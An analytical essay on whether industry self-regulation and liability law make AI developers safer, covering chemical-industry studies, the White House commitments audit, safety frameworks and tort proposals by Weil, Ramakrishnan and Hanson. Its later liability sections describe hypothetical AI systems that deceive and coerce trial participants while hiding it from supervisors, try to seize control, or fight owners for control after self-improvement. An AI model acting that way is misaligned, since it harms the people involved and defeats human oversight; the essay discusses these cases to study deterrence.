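King and Lenox weighted each chemical by how small a spill companies must report to the government, so that more hazardous chemicals counted for more. The reporting threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for rubbing alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much. King and Lenox then estimated how much a factory of a given size and type would normally release, and scored each factory by how far its releases were above or below that estimate.

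Members polluted more than similar companies when the programme began, and King and Lenox found no evidence in any of their tests that membership helped them improve. In direct comparisons, members improved more slowly than non-members. This difference was not statistically significant when they compared each company with itself over time, so King and Lenox are cautious about concluding that the programme did harm. The second test has limited power because it depends on the few companies that joined or left after 1990.

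Pollution from the industry as a whole fell by nearly half over the decade. It fell faster after 1990, but the acceleration came from companies outside Responsible Care. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have turned the attention of campaigners and others towards non-members. If so, outside pressure was improving conduct in the industry, and membership protected companies from some of that pressure.

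Other explanations are possible. Members may have reported their releases more fully in the early years, which would have made them look dirtier than they were. Companies also chose whether to join, and King and Lenox found that larger and better-known ones were more likely to do so. Their analysis covers toxic releases but not the codes' other aims, such as worker safety, and it explains only a small part of why some companies improved more than others. Still, no effect on pollution showed up in ten years of data, which is a serious problem for the programme's supporters.

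### Why a weak promise can succeed politically

Responsible Care could serve its members' purposes even if it failed to reduce pollution. Maxwell and colleagues cite a report that Union Carbide used the programme as a reason to refuse stricter environmental practices. Researchers can test whether such an argument persuades people.

In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) ran experiments on voters, activists and government officials, three groups that often demand environmental rules. They asked participants how strongly they supported strict measures, such as a ban on plastic packaging for food and drink, then described a voluntary programme and asked again. Some programmes were weak (packaging with 30 per cent recycled content) and others stronger (70 per cent), with either half or all companies taking part.

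Fairly modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek strict regulation, especially when every company took part. In simulations Malhotra reports of the possible effects on policy, supporters of regulation prevailed in 68 per cent of cases when companies did nothing, 16 per cent when the whole industry adopted a weak programme, and 4 per cent when it adopted a strong one. The fall seems to have been slight when only some companies joined a strong programme.

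Suppose an industry treats these figures as rough chances of a law that would cost it $2 billion. A weak programme cuts the chance by 52 percentage points and saves an expected $1.04 billion. Replacing it with a strong programme cuts the chance by only another 12 points, worth $240 million. Under the earlier rule for when restraint pays, the industry does better to keep the weak programme if strengthening it would cost more than $240 million.

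The free-rider problem also changes when the public gives little credit for a programme that only half the industry has joined, because each company then has a stronger reason to bring in the rest. But the easiest way to get every company to sign is to require very little of them.

These figures probably overstate how easily a company could forestall a real law. They come from simulations in which nobody had to vote on a bill or faced lobbying. In a real dispute, opponents would also have time to explain why 30 per cent recycled content was inadequate. But the experiments show that a promise can reduce demand for regulation before anyone has checked whether companies are keeping it.

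### When companies do what they promised

Self-regulation has been more successful in the nuclear power industry. King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that sets standards for American nuclear plants. Joseph Rees studied the institute in detail and concluded that it was highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents.

The institute could turn to a regulator. Twice it chose to share its assessment of a plant with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal agency that oversees reactors. The commission could then inspect the plant itself, and in one case it ordered a shutdown. A nuclear operator that ignored the institute therefore risked being shut down as well as being embarrassed in front of other executives. The chemical association relied mainly on that embarrassment to persuade its members.

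King and Lenox conclude that self-regulation may need penalties imposed by well-informed outsiders. Their comparison of the chemical and nuclear industries can't prove this, since the two differed in other ways. There were fewer nuclear operators than chemical companies, and regulation had reduced competition among the nuclear operators, so each had less to gain by cutting corners.

In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) studied American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003 to see which ones kept their commitments to regulate themselves. Facilities were more likely to follow through when regulators were closely watching them and their competitors, and when they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of sanctions. Facilities with a poor history of compliance were less likely to follow through.

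Explicit threats were a bad sign, plausibly because they draw promises from companies that have little interest in keeping them, whereas a company that volunteers is more likely to mean it. Close surveillance works on both kinds of company after they have promised, which would explain why it helped. A lawmaker who wants better conduct might therefore get more from inspections than from a stronger threat, although inspections usually require a law to be in place already, as the Clean Air Act was in this study.

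In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King later argued that effective programmes discipline their members through the threat of government regulation or the power of campaign groups. These programmes also need clear and impartial checks on compliance, often by third parties. On this view, a threat has to continue after companies sign, because it also makes them keep their promise.

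Responsible Care eventually made compliance and auditing mandatory, which Chemical Processing describes as remarkable for a programme with such defensive origins. But members did not face outside certification until 2002, more than twelve years after the programme began.

### What carries over to AI

One difference is that AI has only a handful of frontier developers. This could make self-regulation easier, as having few companies may have done in nuclear power, because the developers can negotiate with each other and an inspector can watch them all.

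But AI developers compete intensely, while regulation had partly shielded nuclear operators from competition. Having only a few firms in an industry doesn't guarantee cooperation either. Arora and Cason, in a study cited by Maxwell and colleagues, found that voluntary cuts under the 33/50 programme were more likely in industries not dominated by a few large firms.

Having few companies also makes it easier to present a promise as industry-wide. If Malhotra and colleagues' results carry over from packaging to AI, the broad participation in the September 2026 White House pact could weaken support for a stricter law even if the pact achieves little. The pact does at least call for independent audits, which Responsible Care lacked in its early years.

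AI products also change much faster than chemical plants. An AI developer has to test each new model, often while a rival is about to release its own, so it has to decide each time whether to keep its promise. If outside checks took twelve years to arrive, as they did for Responsible Care, many generations of models would be released without them.

Perhaps the most important difference is that toxic releases can be measured. The government could publish how many pounds of each chemical a factory emitted, which let King and Lenox show that a respected programme had no visible benefit. No comparable unit exists for the chance that an AI model will help someone build a weapon or escape its developer's control. A developer can report that it ran a set of tests, much as chemical companies reported adopting a set of practices, without anyone knowing how much the danger has fallen.

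Required reports of serious incidents, such as those under California's SB 53, may help with the more common harms but are less useful for catastrophes. King and Lenox decided against judging chemical companies by their accidents, because accidents are so rare that they reveal little about how well a company is run. A careless AI developer could also go several years without a disaster and have the same record as a careful one.

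## What AI companies did when they expected rules

Studies of toxic releases had to compare states and companies that differed in many ways besides the threat of regulation. In an experiment on AI, researchers controlled what managers read about future rules. But those managers worked for companies that buy AI, and the evidence about companies that build frontier models is weaker.

### An experiment on managers

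Lee, Larsen and colleagues (2019), in *How Would AI Regulation Change Firms’ Behavior?*, surveyed 1,245 American managers online. All of them worked in healthcare, retail or transport, at businesses with at least 50 employees. The researchers divided them at random into five groups of about equal size. Everyone first read that early adopters of AI were already benefiting from it. The control group then read that managers would need to think about safety, privacy, bias and transparency, with no mention of the law. Each of the other groups read about one of these instead:

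- the Algorithmic Accountability Act, a bill in Congress that would make companies tell a government agency how their AI systems affect safety, bias and privacy
- the federal regulator for their own industry and its approach to AI
- existing law, under which a company may already be liable for using AI negligently
- a California privacy law due to take effect in January 2020

The managers then said how many business processes they would use AI for in the following year and how important they considered various ethical issues. The control group had also read about ethical issues, so any difference between the groups should come from the mention of law.

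| What managers read about | Planned use of AI | Concerns that rose |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic Accountability Act | Fell by about 16% | Safety |
| Their industry's regulator | No significant change | Safety, bias, transparency |
| Existing law | Fell by slightly more | Safety, privacy |
| California privacy law | Fell | Safety, privacy |

The journal version, *Does Information About AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concerns* (Cuéllar, Larsen and colleagues, 2024), summarizes this as a trade-off in which managers who read about regulation care more about all four issues but intend to adopt less AI. The safety result is the most convincing because concern about safety rose in all four groups, while each of the other three concerns rose in only one or two. With 20 such comparisons (four texts and five issues, the fifth being layoffs), one could easily look significant by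 chance.

Managers planned to use AI in 3.4 business processes on average, and reading about the bill cut this by 0.55. The text gave 2020 as the year the bill would take effect. Congress was still debating a later version in 2022, according to Brookings' *How does information about AI regulation affect managers’ choices?*, a summary by the researchers. The managers had changed their plans in response to a rule that did not arrive on time, which is a clear example of an anticipatory effect, at least on intentions.

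But reading about existing law reduced managers' planned use of AI at least as much as reading about the bill did. The managers were already subject to that law, so reading about it could have alerted them to a new risk only if they hadn't known about it. Lee and colleagues think managers were unsure how existing law applied to AI and had not been giving it much thought. If so, the experiment partly measures the effect of being reminded. A reminder would probably affect a frontier developer less, because its lawyers and lobbyists follow these bills closely.

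Managers who read about the bill also moved 3 percentage points of their AI budget into developing strategy, which took up about 15 per cent of the average budget. Most of the money they moved came from staff training and buying AI packages. The researchers describe this as regulation making firms "think". It isn't clear how much of the money would improve safety, which is also true of the overhead costs that Chang and colleagues measured.

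A company that buys AI can respond cautiously to an expected rule by using less AI, which may cost little. A frontier developer would have to do something much more expensive, such as holding back a model. The fall in planned use also came mainly from firms with revenue below $10 million. Managers of larger firms reacted mostly to the reminder of existing law, which led them to care more about privacy and plan to hire more managers. Their reaction is probably a better guide to how a frontier developer would react, though still a rough one. Brookings warns that the study measured managers' intentions, not their actions, and that regulation may affect producers of AI differently from its users.

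### How staff use an expected rule

Interviews with people who work on AI suggest how an expected rule can affect decisions inside a company. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of staff who work on issues such as fairness, privacy and safety. In more than 120 of them, staff reported that their companies gave this work lower priority than developing and releasing AI systems. These staff were short of people, time and money, and managers often resisted work that would delay a launch.

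Among other arguments, staff cite the law to persuade their managers to support safety work. They present this work as a condition of doing business in regulated markets rather than an optional ethical exercise. Some cite laws already in force, such as Europe's data protection regulation, while others cite laws still to come, such as the EU AI Act. An engineer who wants three weeks to test a model for bias might lose the argument on ethical grounds but win it by pointing out that European regulators will soon ask for the results. Deng and colleagues find that citing the law works especially well in companies with established legal and compliance departments.

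Many companies already employ people who want more safety work and can't get the budget for it. An expected rule helps those people win arguments, so it may have little effect in a company where nobody is arguing for safety work. Economic models of regulatory threats omit this effect because they represent a firm as a single decision-maker.

Some staff also prepared for particular rules. One group of researchers worked with AI developers and compliance specialists to design a template for assessing an AI system's impact. Users praised the template for matching the requirements of the EU AI Act. Others consulted policy experts, including people who had helped draft the Act, to make sure their responsible AI tools would fit it.

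The review is good evidence that staff use anticipated rules in this way, but not of how much money they get by doing so. Most of the studies rely on interviews, and interviewees may overestimate how persuasive they were. Staff also appeal to customer demand and the company's reputation, so it is hard to tell which argument worked. A better test would compare budgets at similar companies before and after a rule became more likely.

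More money for responsible AI doesn't guarantee safer products either. Deng and colleagues warn of symbolic compliance, in which a company sets up committees and documents that satisfy a regulator but change little else. They describe studies of finance, healthcare and human resources, where privacy and discrimination laws already applied. Companies there often made fairness testing a formal requirement, but rarely gave staff the support or expertise to do it properly.

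Few of the 161 studies in the review cover generative AI, and the review calls for research inside OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. Outsiders have mostly had to rely on what those companies publish.

### Scoring the White House promises

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, by Jennifer Wang and three co-authors, is the most systematic attempt to check whether AI companies kept the promises they made at the White House in 2023. It scores all 16 companies that eventually signed. The scores come from 30 yes-or-no questions, which follow the wording of the eight commitments where possible. For example, the commitment to protect model weights became three questions: whether the company keeps the weights in a secure environment, whether it has a programme to detect insider threats, and whether it limits access to staff who need it.

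A company earned a point if material it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it did what the question described. Two of the researchers answered every question separately and agreed 76 per cent of the time. The whole team then settled the disagreements, many of which arose because the promises were vague. For instance, it isn't obvious what a company must do to "empower" its trust and safety team.

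The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, Anthropic scored 80 per cent, and Apple, which signed a year after the first companies, came last with 13 per cent. The average for protecting model weights was only 17 per cent, and 11 companies scored zero. (The paper is inconsistent here. One of its tables gives Palantir full marks, which would raise the average to 23 per cent, but the text lists Palantir among the 11.)

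Some of the high scores mean less than they seem to. Companies averaged 92 per cent on marking AI-generated sound and images, but those whose models produced neither passed automatically. The eight companies to which the promise applied averaged 84 per cent. All 16 published something about what their models could do, but they would presumably have done so anyway to sell the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had tested their models for every kind of risk named in the promises.

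The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 per cent, compared with 45 per cent for the eight that signed that September. Both groups had more than 15 months to act before the scoring, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices fitted the promises better. The individual scores support this. Six of the July signatories were large developers that also belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, and they averaged 74 per cent. The seventh, Inflection, scored 37 per cent, below the average for the later group. The kind of company therefore seems to matter more than when it signed. Some of the later signatories hardly develop models, so the promise to protect model weights barely applied to them.

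A low score may mean that a company did little, or only that it published little. Only one of the eight commitments was about public reporting, and a company has good reason not to describe in detail how it protects its model weights. But secrecy probably doesn't fully explain the low scores, because for each of the three questions about weights, at least one company had published enough to earn the point.

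Scores can also be too generous. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, even though, as Wang and colleagues note, encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child exploitation there. OpenAI got full marks for red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Yet Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* cites a *Washington Post* report that OpenAI had rushed internal testing of its GPT-4o model into one week. One insider told the newspaper that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. A published account of testing shows that tests took place, but not that they were thorough or that the company would have delayed the model over bad results.

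The scores are even weaker evidence of whether the promises changed anything. Nobody scored the same companies before July 2023, and the researchers searched for material from the beginning of that year, so a company could earn a point for something it had done months before it signed. Scoring older documents with the same questions would help, but it would still be hard to separate the effect of the promises from that of the surge of public interest in AI at the time.

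The audit establishes only that, more than a year after making these promises to the White House, most companies had not shown the public that they were keeping them. The companies scored badly on security, where outsiders can't see what they do, which could suggest that they signed to forestall regulation. But a company that protected its weights well without disclosing it would have got the same score.

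### From voluntary frameworks to legal duties

Companies then made more detailed promises. In September 2023, Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework, a policy that sets out which AI capabilities a developer treats as dangerous and what safeguards those capabilities require. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised governments to manage frontier AI risks in a similar way. By early 2026, 11 companies besides Anthropic had adopted frameworks, according to Williams and Freund's GovAI post *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

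Lawmakers then made much of this compulsory. Williams and Freund write that the voluntary frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. The details of the EU's requirements are in the safety and security chapter of a code of practice for general-purpose AI. Developers must meet the legal duties the code explains whether or not they sign it. Illinois has since passed a law too. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three state laws as dealing with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

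California's SB 53 leaves many of the important choices to developers. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026), the law relies on them to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and gives government bodies the power to verify their claims. A developer that already had a framework had therefore done much of the work needed to comply, but the law made the framework mandatory. The developer also had to report serious incidents and could face civil penalties.

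Anthropic now has both a voluntary policy and a separate compliance framework, which it published to meet its legal obligations. When it revised the voluntary policy in February 2026, it dropped an implied promise to pause development if it could not keep risks acceptably low. Williams and Freund note that the regular risk reports it promised in the same revision broadly match the expectations in SB 53 and the EU code. A company with two such documents can presumably weaken the voluntary one without breaking the law, as long as it follows the compulsory one.

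Companies may have forestalled stricter rules. A law that requires companies to write and publish their own policies adds little burden for those that already have them. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that SB 53 was weaker after lobbying by the technology industry and had lost safety and liability provisions. The voluntary frameworks may also have reduced demand for stricter rules, as weak programmes did in the experiments by Malhotra and colleagues.

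Companies may also comply with framework laws only on paper. Deng and colleagues cite legal research on American employers, who responded to vague anti-discrimination laws by setting up procedures that courts accepted as evidence of diligence, even where the employers' practices had not changed. A judge or regulator could similarly give a developer credit for a well-written framework without checking whether its engineers follow it.

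The other interpretation is that the companies built a model for real regulation. Lawmakers face what the Carnegie Endowment calls an evidence dilemma. If they act early, they may lock in rules that don't work, and if they wait, they may leave people exposed to serious harm. Voluntary promises can help because, as several people told Transformer, they let policymakers see prototypes of possible policies in action. A legislator who has watched developers use safety frameworks for two years knows that requiring one is at least possible.

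California's disclosure requirements also drew on expert advice, not just on what the companies had written. Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* announced the main requirements in July 2025 and credited the recommendations of an expert working group that the governor had convened.

These interpretations depend on what lawmakers would have done without the frameworks. The frameworks probably left the public less protected if California would otherwise have passed a stricter law, but probably helped if it would have passed nothing. The governor had vetoed a stricter bill in 2024, which suggests that a much tougher law would have been hard to enact there, although the voluntary frameworks may have made the veto easier to defend. It seems most likely that the frameworks made a law easier to pass but also milder. If companies hoped to avoid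 binding rules altogether, they failed in three states and the EU.

This evidence doesn't establish why companies wrote the frameworks. Anthropic published its policy two years before the governor signed SB 53, so it can't have been preparing for that law in particular, though it may well have expected regulation of some kind. The companies that signed in Seoul were responding to a request from governments. A developer may also want its own practices to become law because its competitors would then have to pay for the same precautions.

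Now that developers have seen voluntary policies turn into legal duties, they may write the next ones differently. Maxwell warned about revealing too much to regulators, and for that reason a developer that plans to have outsiders test every model might leave that plan out of its framework, in case lawmakers make it compulsory. A developer that wants its rivals to face the same tests might instead publish its plans in as much detail as it can.

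## How the prospect of being sued changes safety decisions

A safety framework can matter in court as well as in a legislature. If a model injures someone, the victim's lawyers can compare what the developer did with what it and its rivals said they do. The prospect of such a lawsuit gives developers a financial reason to reduce a risk before anyone is hurt.

Suppose a developer thinks a new model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $5 billion of damage to outsiders, and that a court would make it pay in full. Its expected liability is $5 million. A $2 million round of testing that halved the risk would save the developer an expected $2.5 million, so the testing is worth doing. If the developer thinks victims would win only half the time, the expected saving falls to $1.25 million, which is less than the testing costs. The saving is worth even less if any payment is years away.

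The prospect of being sued can make AI companies more careful even if nobody files a lawsuit, according to Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University. In an interview by Filan, *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, he says that ideally companies would try so hard to avoid large judgments that they never had to pay one.

The prospect of a lawsuit probably affects safety decisions most when the likely victims are not the developer's customers. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025), a review of theory and evidence, notes that buyers already reward safer products to some extent, and that greater liability sometimes has little or no effect on product safety. A patient whose hospital loses power in a cyberattack has no influence as a buyer over the developer whose model made the attack possible.

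### Negligence and strict liability

Under negligence, a company pays only if it failed to take reasonable care and this failure caused the injury. Under strict liability, it pays for the harm it caused no matter how careful it was. American courts reserve strict liability mainly for activities they consider abnormally dangerous. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger as examples.

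Ramakrishnan writes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that negligence is the only one of these rules that clearly applies to AI developers today. Some states may also treat AI models as products, whose sellers face a separate set of rules. But the usual test for a flawed design is whether a reasonable alternative would have prevented the injury, which is close to the test for negligence.

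Negligence law can make a voluntary practice nearly mandatory. The victim has to identify a precaution that the developer should have taken, and the easiest one to identify is one that other developers already take. If Anthropic and Google DeepMind both ran a certain test and Meta released a harmful model without it, the victim could argue that a reasonable developer would have run the test. Weil told Filan that courts could similarly treat ignoring guidelines from NIST, the US standards agency, as evidence of negligence, though not conclusive evidence.

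Under negligence law, a developer's published framework could raise the legal risk for rivals that do less. It could also help cautious staff at those companies win internal arguments. Ramakrishnan points out that a company's chief lawyer can tell its leaders that matching or exceeding best practice offers some protection from a ruinous judgment. But if no developer runs a particular test, a victim will find it harder to show that a reasonable developer would have run it. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), Weil argues that negligence pushes developers only to adopt established precautions, while strict liability would also reward them for discovering better ones.

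Weil's other argument for strict liability is that negligence cases tend to focus on the details of how someone acted. When a driver hits a pedestrian, courts ask whether the driver was speeding or drunk, not whether the trip was worth the risk. Weil fears that courts would similarly ask how carefully a developer built a dangerous model without asking whether the developer should have built it at all.

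Ramakrishnan thinks this is wrong as a matter of law. Courts have said that a drug company is negligent if it sells a drug that it should know is too harmful for anyone to take. In an English case about a stray cricket ball, a judge wrote that if people could not play cricket on a ground without creating a substantial risk, they should not play there at all. Ramakrishnan expects juries to treat the release of an uncontrollable model in the same way. He also looked for AI developers who had argued in court that nobody could have predicted or prevented their model's behaviour, and found none. The developers all claimed instead to have taken reasonable precautions.

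The choice between negligence and strict liability also affects which models developers release. Suppose a model would earn its developer $60 million but, even with every reasonable precaution, would cause an expected $100 million of harm. Under negligence, a developer that takes those precautions pays nothing if courts consider the release itself reasonable, so it releases the model. Under strict liability, it expects to lose $40 million and holds the model back. Holding it back is better for society unless the model also brings the public benefits that the developer can't charge for, such as helping defenders fix insecure software. If those benefits were worth $90 million, strict liability would prevent a release that would leave society $50 million better off.

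This is Ramakrishnan's main reason for preferring negligence. Weil replies that governments should pay for such benefits directly, through grants or prizes, instead of letting developers impose risks on other people. Weil's answer is neater in principle, but it works only if governments subsidise the right models.

### A reason not to look

The fear of lawsuits can also discourage a company from looking for dangers in its own models. If a developer tests for a danger and finds it, the results are evidence that the developer knew. If it releases the model anyway, a court may add punitive damages, which punish a defendant on top of compensating the victim. Ramakrishnan compares this to the situation of companies that make toxic substances, which have sometimes had good financial reasons not to study their own products. The problem could be worse in AI because outsiders rely heavily on developers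 to discover what their models can do.

Liability can favour publishing a model's weights, even though this is riskier than keeping the model on the developer's own servers. When the developer hosts the model, its records may show that a hacker used it. Once the weights are published, anyone can run a copy, and victims may never prove which model the hacker used. Under negligence, the developer has to weigh the advantage of being hard to trace against the risk that a jury will consider publishing the weights careless. Ramakrishnan argues that strict liability removes that worry.

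Legislatures could reduce the problem by imposing extra damages on developers that failed to investigate a harm or to hire independent evaluators. Ramakrishnan doubts this would be enough and concludes that the law should require developers to investigate risks before anyone is hurt.

### Harms too large to pay for

A company is judgment-proof if it can't pay the damages a court could award. It can lose only what it owns, so a larger catastrophe does not increase the penalty.

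Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer with $5 billion in assets whose model might cause $200 billion of damage. The developer can choose a basic, advanced or comprehensive safety regime. The first three columns below are his figures, and the others follow from them, assuming the developer is strictly liable. Both totals include the cost of the safety regime.

| Safety regime | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Expected total cost to the developer | Expected total cost to society |
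|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $100m | $4bn |
| Basic | $10m | 1% | $60m | $2.01bn |
| Advanced | $50m | 0.5% | $75m | $1.05bn |
| Comprehensive | $200m | 0.1% | $205m | $400m |

The comprehensive regime is best for society, but the developer does best with the basic one. Moving from basic to advanced safety costs an extra $40 million and prevents an expected $1 billion of damage, but it saves the developer only $25 million because the developer can't lose more than $5 billion.

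A negligence rule can do better here. If a court would excuse a developer that had adopted the advanced regime, the developer would prefer that regime to the basic one, because spending $50 million would remove the threat of a judgment. If the court would excuse only the comprehensive regime, the developer would have to spend $200 million to avoid an expected loss of $50 million, so it would go back to the basic regime. Negligence therefore reduces the judgment-proof problem only when the precautions courts demand are fairly cheap compared with what the company has to lose.

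A company that has already caused a disaster may become more reckless. If it expects a judgment to bankrupt it in two years, it has little left to lose and may gamble on a risky new product that could earn enough to save it. Ramakrishnan worries that an AI developer in this position would race even faster towards superhuman AI.

Extinction is the extreme case, since it would leave no one to bring a lawsuit and no court to hear it. Weil told Filan that American law also has a gap here. In almost every state, a lawsuit over a death can cover the victim's medical bills and suffering, and the losses of surviving relatives, but not the value of the victim's life to the victim. Read literally, the law would put the damages for a quick, painless extinction at zero. Weil doesn't expect courts to reason this way, but he would like legislatures to close the gap.

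### Whether large developers are judgment-proof

Writers on AI liability disagree about how much this problem affects the largest companies. In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, Friedman (2025) argues that no single developer could pay for a true catastrophe. He notes that Hurricane Katrina caused an estimated $125 billion of damage and that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion by one estimate.

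Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, also considered this the industry's main problem until he looked at the companies' finances. He asked whether each could survive a $20 billion judgment, roughly the most that commercial insurance could cover. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft each had net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars and clearly could. Several start-ups plausibly could not, and he was unsure about OpenAI.

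Trout's figures date from 2025, and the start-ups' finances change quickly. He thought Anthropic, which investors then valued at about $60 billion, might be an exception among the smaller start-ups because it could probably raise more money after such a judgment. He expects each start-up to become either very judgment-proof or not judgment-proof at all.

Friedman and Trout disagree mostly because they have different disasters in mind. The richest developers could pay for an accident costing $20 billion, and perhaps for one on the scale of Hurricane Katrina, but none could pay for a pandemic. Existing liability law can therefore deter large developers from causing quite serious harms, but it does much less to prevent the catastrophes that most worry AI safety researchers.

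Trout also doubts that money is the main constraint. He suspects that the heads of OpenAI and xAI would not behave very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash in case of an accident. He thinks the race for market share distorts their decisions at least as much.

### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil proposes making developers pay for catastrophes they risked but did not cause. He calls a risk uninsurable if the resulting harm would be too large for any company or insurer to pay for. Since no court could collect damages after such a catastrophe, he wants courts to charge developers for the uninsurable risk when a smaller accident reveals it.

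Weil imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and coerces them, and it hides this from its human supervisors. The drug injures 100 participants, who sue. The case would proceed as follows:

1. The court works out ordinary compensation. If each participant suffered $100,000 of harm, the total is $10 million.
2. It estimates the uninsurable risk that the developer took by deploying the system. Suppose there was a 0.2 per cent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected harm is $2 billion.
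3. It adds this amount as punitive damages and divides it among the participants, who each receive $20 million on top of their compensation.

The second step depends on the kind of failure. A system that deceives its supervisors to recruit enough people for a drug trial might have done something far worse if it had a more ambitious goal, and its developer probably couldn't have been confident that the failure would be so limited.

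The same method can put a price on extinction. In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, Weil uses the example of a system that carried a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. US regulators value a life at about $10 million when they weigh the costs and benefits of safety rules. At that rate, the lives of 8 billion people are worth $80 quadrillion, and a one-in-a-million chance of losing them costs $80 billion. Each of the 100 participants would receive $800 million in punitive damages. (Weil has suggested that some of this money might go to someone other than the victims, since its purpose is deterrence.)

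A risky system may injure many people in different ways, so Weil has a formula for each victim's share:

S = N × (C<sub>P</sub> / C<sub>T</sub>) × (E<sub>P</sub> / E<sub>A</sub>)

N is the expected uninsurable harm, here $80 billion. C<sub>P</sub> is the victim's compensation, and C<sub>T</sub> is the total compensable harm expected from the system. E<sub>P</sub> measures how much precautions against the victim's injury would also reduce the risk of catastrophe. It is 1 if precautions that halve the risk of the injury would also halve the risk of catastrophe, and 0.2 if they would cut the risk of catastrophe by only 10 per cent. E<sub>A</sub> is the average of E<sub>P</sub> across all the injuries.

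Suppose half the compensable harm came from deception, with a measure of 1, and half from errors in dosage instructions, with a measure of 0.2. The average measure would be 0.6. Victims of the deception would share about $67 billion, and victims of the dosage errors about $13 billion. The weighting ties most of the penalty to deception, the kind of failure that could lead to catastrophe.

The awards need to be higher if the developer might not have caused any accident. Suppose the developer saw only a 10 per cent chance of a near miss that would end in court when it deployed the system. An $80 billion award would then have an expected cost of $8 billion. For the developer to take the whole risk into account, the award would have to be $800 billion. Weil describes C<sub>T</sub> both as the harm that the developer should have expected in advance and as the harm that the system actually did,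 but the formula produces the $800 billion award only under the first description.

An award of this size could bankrupt the developer, which would bring back the judgment-proof problem. The same is true if the risk of extinction is much higher than one in a million. A one-in-a-thousand risk would require an award of at least $80 trillion, and a developer that couldn't pay a tenth of that would gain nothing from reducing the risk to one in ten thousand. Weil acknowledged to Filan that the award would be too big to collect if the chance of catastrophe were very high. His remedy works best for risks that are small but still far too large for the developer to ignore.

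### Whether courts could do this

American courts normally award punitive damages only against defendants who acted with malice or recklessness. The Supreme Court has also held that the constitutional right to due process limits how far punitive damages can exceed compensation. In Weil's trillion-dollar example, punitive damages are 200 times compensation, and in the extinction example they are 8,000 times compensation.

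Weil replies that his proposal fits the main economic purpose of punitive damages, which is to deter conduct that compensation alone would not deter enough. The economists Polinsky and Shavell made a similar argument decades ago, but courts did not follow them, and Weil told Filan that he doesn't expect judges to follow him either. He has more hope for legislation, which would also give companies the fair warning that due process requires. When state legislatures have changed liability law, they have nearly always done so to protect defendants, so this reform would be unusual. Weil thinks it might become possible if the public were already demanding something more drastic, such as a ban.

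Juries would also have to estimate tiny probabilities. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, expects their estimates to be so inconsistent that developers might consider good lawyers a better investment than safety. Weil answers that any policy for reducing AI risk has to rest on some estimate of that risk, and that a jury would at least have seen one failure and heard from experts on both sides. The jury would have to decide, without hindsight, what a reasonable developer should have believed at deployment. Weil says random errors would not matter much as long as juries were not biased in one direction.

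That last condition is hard to meet. A jury that chose a probability of one in 100,000 instead of one in a million would raise the award from $80 billion to $800 billion, and probably nobody could prove it wrong. Even if juries were right on average, the highest awards would have less effect on a developer that couldn't pay them in full. Still, Weil is right that regulators would face a similar problem with less information, since they would have to set their rules before the system had failed.

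### Whether there would be near misses

A developer could also respond by preventing small incidents without making a catastrophe less likely. For example, it might train a model never to lie in clinical trials but leave the underlying tendency to deceive in place. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil concedes this and says it is why the punitive damages formula should give so much weight to the connection between the injury and the larger risk. With that weighting, a developer gains little by preventing accidents unrelated to catastrophe. But the formula applies only when someone has been injured and can sue, so a developer that prevented every near miss would pay no punitive damages, however dangerous its model remained.

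Some dangers may give no warning. Filan suggested that a very capable AI might either behave well or do something terrible and get away with it, with little in between. Weil replied that some systems would probably try to seize control and fail, and that others would reveal themselves early because they cared only about a narrow goal and did not mind being caught. In *The limits of liability* (2024), he accepts that developers would have too little reason to prevent a catastrophe if they were confident it would come without warning. He adds that liability does little to influence governments that run their own AI projects, or foreign developers with few assets in the country where the harm occurs.

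The economist Robin Hanson proposed a version of the near-miss idea for sudden AI takeoff, sometimes called "foom". In the scenario he addresses in *Foom Liability*, an AI system improves itself very quickly, its goals change, and its owners notice nothing until it can resist them. Hanson considers this unlikely, but he wanted a policy that would help if he was wrong and cost little if he was right. Since the scenario requires so many things to happen together, he argues, there should be many near misses for each full catastrophe. He would make developers strictly liable for these, with damages of

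D = (M + H) × F<sup>N</sup>

Here H is the harm to the victims, and M and F are numbers that lawmakers would choose. N is the number of the following conditions that contributed to the harm:

- the AI was improving itself
- it acted as an agent
- it could do a wide range of tasks
- it deliberately deceived people
- its owner monitored it negligently
- its values changed greatly
- it fought its owner for control of itself
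- it stole property from others

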